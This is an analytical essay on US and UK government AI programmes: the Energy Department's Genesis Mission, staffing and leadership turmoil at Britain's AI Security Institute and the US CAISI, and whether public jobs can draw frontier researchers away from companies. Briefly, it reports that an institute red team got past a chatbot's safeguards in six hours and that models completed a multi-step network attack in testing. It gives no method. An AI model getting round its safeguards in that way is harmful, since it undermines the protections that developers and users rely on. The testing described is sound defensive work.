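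Gil hopes scientific data will extend AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. If AI companies run short of other training data, they may want experimental results for their general models, especially results from automated laboratories, where robots can test a model's predictions. But start-ups including Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised a lot of money to build such laboratories themselves, so a researcher who wants to combine AI with experiments can already do it in the private sector.

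The old nuclear records are closer to what a language model could use, since many are written reports. However, a model trained on classified weapons research might reveal it to anyone who asked the right questions, so the government would presumably have to classify the model too. Only people with clearance could work on it, which would exclude many of the foreign-born researchers whom companies compete for. Classifying the model would help keep weapons secrets inside the laboratory, but the researchers' knowledge of how to train models would still be just as useful to a company.

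AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of an AI breakthrough built on government-supported data. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, which began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Because the data were public, John Jumper and his colleagues could build AlphaFold at a company without joining a national laboratory. The data bank was very valuable to science, but it did not keep the people who used it in public employment.

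### Why researchers can stay at their companies

The main argument against using data and computing as a draw is that the government already shares them with the AI companies. By December 2025 the Energy Department had signed initial agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI and Google. IFP lists Anthropic as a signatory, but the department's own list of more than 60 partners in mid-2026 did not include it.

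The Genesis Mission Consortium expects its members to contribute computing power, access to AI models, expertise or other help. In return, they can benefit from the department's data, expertise and facilities. An OpenAI researcher who wants to work with fusion data can ask OpenAI to arrange it and still keep her pay and shares.

The Energy Department has worked to make access easy. In July it showed a video of the Genesis platform at a conference in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single login for both laboratories and private companies, and a gateway where scientists can choose a frontier model and start using it without a purchasing process.

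The gateway could help the laboratories keep their scientists. A physicist at Oak Ridge who can use the best commercial models has less reason to leave for a company that makes them. But the physicist would get new models later than the companies' own staff, and the laboratory would depend on the companies for one of its most important tools.

A government could make its resources more attractive by letting only laboratory employees use Solstice, or by withholding the best experimental data from the companies. Some researchers might then move, particularly those whose employers give them too little computing power for safety work. But the companies contribute to Genesis because they benefit from it. If the government shut them out, they could withdraw their models and engineers, and many of the 157 companies in the first round of projects would lose data they were using to design better reactors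 or materials. The government would give up a good deal of useful science to recruit researchers, most of whom already have better computers.

Sharing also does little to contain know-how, because Genesis puts company engineers and laboratory scientists on the same teams, where they will learn from each other. A programme to speed up science should do this, and the risk is small for most of this research. But a project meant to slow the spread of methods for training frontier models would need very different rules.

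### Budget cuts and new recruits

The laboratories' appeal also depends on whether the money will last. The executive order that created Genesis provided no money, so the department paid for the first $320 million of awards partly with funds Congress approved in July 2025 and partly from existing programmes. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Congress would have to spend more on research and pass a law making Genesis permanent for the effort to survive.

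The administration proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science for 2026. Based on the office's 2024 budget, that would be about $575 million, considerably more than the first Genesis awards. Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, told Gil at the House hearing that the administration had also cancelled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". In November 2026 Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

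The department has also lost staff. In 2025 the government offered federal employees a deferred resignation, which let them stop work and stay on the payroll for some months. Allsup (2026), in *What's left of the federal government's energy innovation staff*, reports on government auditors' new figures for how many Energy Department employees accepted. The Federation of American Scientists found in *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) that the department's activity had begun to recover in 2026, but warned that it would fall short without more hiring aimed at the gaps.

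Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so the resignation offer did not apply to them. But they rely on department officials to award funds and negotiate partnerships, and IFP says Genesis needs experienced people for this work. The departures also make it harder to attract researchers to public jobs by offering security. A researcher might leave a rich company for lower pay at a stable laboratory with ten years of funding, but would be less likely to do so for a programme that might not outlast the president's term.

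In its July announcement, the department counted projects and institutions rather than people who had changed employer. Its staffing plans mostly involve training new people. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports a goal of training 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers, along with a new graduate fellowship.

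These programmes could eventually make AI skills less scarce and so ease the bidding for ordinary AI staff, but they are unlikely to produce many people who can lead the training of a frontier model. Some recruits may also end up at the companies. The fellowship offers research experience with industry partners as well as at the national laboratories (the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026)). A company could therefore get to know a promising student before the laboratory had a permanent job to offer.

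## How government AI institutes have hired and kept staff

Britain and the United States already employ some people who used to work at frontier AI companies. Both countries founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. Their hiring gives some idea of who will leave a company for a public job, how long they stay and where they go next, although neither government meant to slow the race for talent.

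### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired. It had just over 30 technical staff early on and later grew to more than 100. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million ($87 million) a year and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The whole budget would pay for about 43 frontier researchers at $2 million a year each.

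The institute pays far less than that, and recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". "Many" could mean ten people or fifty. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and then joined the institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Hiring him kept a promising person away from the companies without taking an employee from any of them.

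Besides a salary, Hogarth gave up a stake in Anthropic, where he had been an early investor. He sold it after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion. A stake worth $1 million at the lower valuation could have grown to more than $200 million, although new shares issued in between would have reduced the gain.

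The institute's best-known recruit from a company was Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported his appointment as research director in February, and he started that April. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and that very few senior technical people were working closely with policymakers. He told TIME that companies would find it hard to put safety first even if they wanted to.

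Irving had another reason, which was close to the proposal's aim. He thought safety work at a company also speeds up AI progress in general, and this made him uncomfortable even though he believed the benefits often justified it. A public job removed that discomfort. He was writing to attract recruits, so he had reason to be positive, but his account suggests that some senior researchers will move to government because of the work's purpose.

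Irving left the AI Security Institute after about two years. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says he is returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons and will start a non-profit to work on alignment. He will continue to advise the institute, which now lists him as its former chief scientist.

When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety research because companies had better access to large models. He now calls that "a bad take". Some work still needs a company, such as experiments that require full-scale training or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. But he thinks company safety teams try a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent groups could try others. This is one person's judgment, though he has worked on both sides, and it weakens the objection that safety researchers are wasted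 outside companies.

### What British staff can see

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, because it might help people break into computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In related tests, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how.

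The companies use this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none that its American counterpart had. So a public body can do useful research on frontier models without building them, if the companies cooperate.

Accounts differ on how much the companies tell the institute. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the companies explain their safety procedures but not their training methods. An employee would then learn much about what unreleased models can do and how their safeguards fail, but little about how to build such models.

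Several of the institute's leaders have moved up or sideways within government. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became interim head of AI at the parent department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him in 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. These posts let senior staff advance without returning to a company. But GCHQ is also a public employer, so hiring Beaumont did not draw anyone away from AI companies.

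### The American centre from 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety, and his job was to design and run tests for dangerous abilities, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He had since founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, so the government gained one of the field's leading researchers without taking him from a frontier company.

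The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down soon after President Trump took office in January 2025. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she then joined Anthropic to run its "beneficial deployments". Anthropic also hired several other former Biden officials, which may have worsened its relations with the new administration.

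That February, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The plan covered employees on probation, the early period of a federal job when dismissal is easiest. Because the institute was new, most of its staff were still on probation. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether officials objected to their work or found them easy to fire. Any new federal agency would have this weakness, since nearly all its researchers would be on probation at once. A contractor-run national laboratory could avoid it by writing its own employment contracts.

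The institute survived, but in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Commerce Department made it AI companies' main point of contact in government for testing their models. CyberScoop reports that the centre had already begun informal tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

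### The American centre in 2026

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. In 2026 it could also use half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would mean CAISI has about 30 people at most if both counts cover the same kinds of staff.

| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Perhaps 30 people |
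| Annual budget | $87 million | $10–15 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by agreement with companies | Yes, by agreement with companies |
| Public reports | Yes, though it keeps much of its work private | None since the order to stop in June 2026 |
| Leadership in 2026 | Interim director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |

The order to stop publishing followed a 2 June executive order that had the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the stop as a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that outside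 researchers benefit from the reports, and that the centre had used them to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

Biologists in Scott Stern's study accepted lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish. CAISI's researchers may have made a similar choice, but the government then withdrew that freedom without raising their pay. Classifying findings about new attack methods may be sensible, but a general halt to publication also blocks results that would help defenders.

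The centre also had little influence over major decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the June export order, but Transformer found that senior officials and business leaders close to the president affected the outcome far more. Technical people who join a government to affect its decisions may not stay long if nobody uses their work.

By November 2026 the organisation had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president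 could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Christiano had by then spent about two and a half years in government. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and sits on its safety committee. He remains a senior technical adviser at the centre, but he stays out of everything related to OpenAI and all model evaluations, so he no longer helps with the work the government hired him to do.

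### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to direct CAISI. Of the centre's known appointments, his most closely matched the proposal, because he came from the technical staff of a leading company. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job.

The timing was bad for anyone from Anthropic, which was fighting the government in court. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked at Anthropic, and that officials asked him to resign.

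The government gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department picked somebody else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated in July that Burns had not finished joining. Other unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment.

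These accounts overlap considerably. A new federal employee can easily spend four days on paperwork, and officials who hadn't heard of the appointment could have objected to the Anthropic connection when they learned of it. The department's statement also left out a possible reason for caution, which is that any Anthropic shares Burns held would have been a conflict of interest because CAISI tests the company's models. But Hogarth, who had a similar conflict in Britain, sold his shares and kept his post.

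Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but the department's April statement had called him the next director and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

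A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who saw this would have good reason to hesitate. If the government dismissed her, her old company might not take her back or restore the unvested shares she had given up. Suppose joining the government would cost her $5 million, so she would do it only if she valued the public work at least that much. If she thinks she has a one-in-four chance of being pushed out almost at once, she would have to value the full job at about $6.7 million. Political risk therefore acts like a further pay cut. The risk is largest for people from companies that have quarrelled with the government, and governments can recruit frontier researchers from only a few companies.

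One removal during an unusual lawsuit does not mean every appointment would end this way. Relations can also improve quickly. By early May, Trump was saying he expected to get along with Anthropic. But such quick changes make planning harder, because a researcher has to guess how the president will feel about her former employer two years from now. In June the administration also removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reports that the administration defended the change as a way to make staff more accountable and deal with poor performance.

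Britain's institute has had steadier political support. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it and appointed its chief technology officer as an adviser. An American laboratory could give staff some of the same security through long contracts with a large payment for early dismissal, though a government could still stop the laboratory from doing useful work.

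### Temporary jobs and part-time officers

Some American schemes try to attract technologists by offering short-term jobs. The US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025, planned to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for up to two years. Its partner companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. Companies could also nominate their own employees for a period of public service. The scheme may improve government software, but it also trains possible recruits for technology companies.

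The Army asks for much less time. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were to serve about 120 hours a year, or 6% of a normal working year, and could keep their company jobs. The Army gets advice from people it could not hire full-time, and the companies keep nearly all of the executives' working time.

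CAISI has offered several ways to work with it, including ordinary federal jobs and guest research posts (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). Guest posts might attract people who would refuse a permanent job, but these researchers would need another source of income and an employer to return to, often a university or company.

Temporary officials often return to their previous work. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports such a move by the federal chief information officer, after thousands of technologists had left the government. The table shows what six people in different kinds of public post did next.

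| Person | Public post | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute | Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of the British institute | His own alignment non-profit, while advising the institute |
| Oliver Ilott | Director of the British institute | Senior post in the same government department |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute | OpenAI Foundation's board, while advising the US centre |
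| Greg Barbaccia | US federal chief information officer | Palantir, his former employer |
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser | Co-chair of the president's science council |

David Sacks was a special government employee who did not work his 130 days consecutively (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). His new council also includes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so company leaders can advise the government without leaving their companies.

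Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 former chief AI officers, who oversaw the use of AI at federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had, which suggests that public service rarely turns someone from industry into a lifelong official. But these officers are a poor match for frontier researchers, because they didn't build models and, as FedScoop reports, many held the title alongside another technology or data job.

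### What people carry back to the companies

A two-year government job can keep some know-how from spreading between AI companies, because training methods change so fast. If a researcher leaves OpenAI after its latest training run and tests models in London for two years, much of what she knew will be obsolete by the time she joins Anthropic. The delay is less effective for judgment about which experiments to try, because that stays useful longer than knowledge of specific methods.

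It also works only if she learns no newer methods in her public job. The British institute seems to meet this condition fairly well, because companies give it models to test and apparently keep their training methods private. A public laboratory that trained frontier models would not meet it, because staff on two-year contracts would take its newest methods with them when they left.

Staff who test models learn a different kind of secret. Someone who has spent months breaking the safeguards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models knows the weaknesses of all three, and any of those companies might want to hire them. The harm may be modest if the companies have already fixed the faults, and most governments would want knowledge of better safeguards to spread. Knowledge of a competitor's unreleased model is more commercially sensitive, but it quickly loses its value once the model comes out.

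Part-time service does not delay the use of know-how in industry, because an executive who advises the Army for a few days and then returns to Meta keeps applying it there. The executive may also learn which technologies the government wants to buy. If the aim is to contain know-how, a long full-time post without access to training methods is much better than a part-time commission or a short contract at a laboratory that builds models.

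### Too few people to affect company hiring

The two institutes together have perhaps 130 staff, many of whom never worked at a frontier company. By the count that 宁明亮Seerning cited, Meta alone hired 778 research scientists in a year. At that rate, Meta would need about seven weeks to hire as many people as the British institute's whole technical staff.

A generous estimate is that the institutes have hired 20 people directly from a pool of 1,000 frontier researchers. In the earlier toy model, losing that 2% without replacing them would delay a 24-month goal by about six days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the recruits whose work is public, such as Irving and Leung, were known mainly for safety or governance rather than for training more powerful models.

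If the companies had 500 safety staff, the same 20 people would make up 4% of them. The institutes may therefore have shrunk the companies' safety teams more than they slowed AI development, though the British institute's record of finding weaknesses suggests that its staff have kept doing useful safety work.

The institutes have not noticeably raised market salaries for researchers either, because they mostly hire people who have chosen to accept less. This lets them avoid competing with companies on pay, but it also limits how many researchers they can hire. To affect the companies' hiring, a government would need to recruit many more people like Irving, or pay enough to attract researchers who do not share his motives.

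Congress has considered enlarging the American centre. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for it, enough to support about 115 technical staff if the centre spent as much per technical employee as the British institute does. A House spending rule limited a separate bill to $20 million, but that bill would also write the centre into law, which might reassure recruits. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, including Energy, which already has computing agreements with AI companies.

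In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. The task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), so its report would be due in early February 2027.
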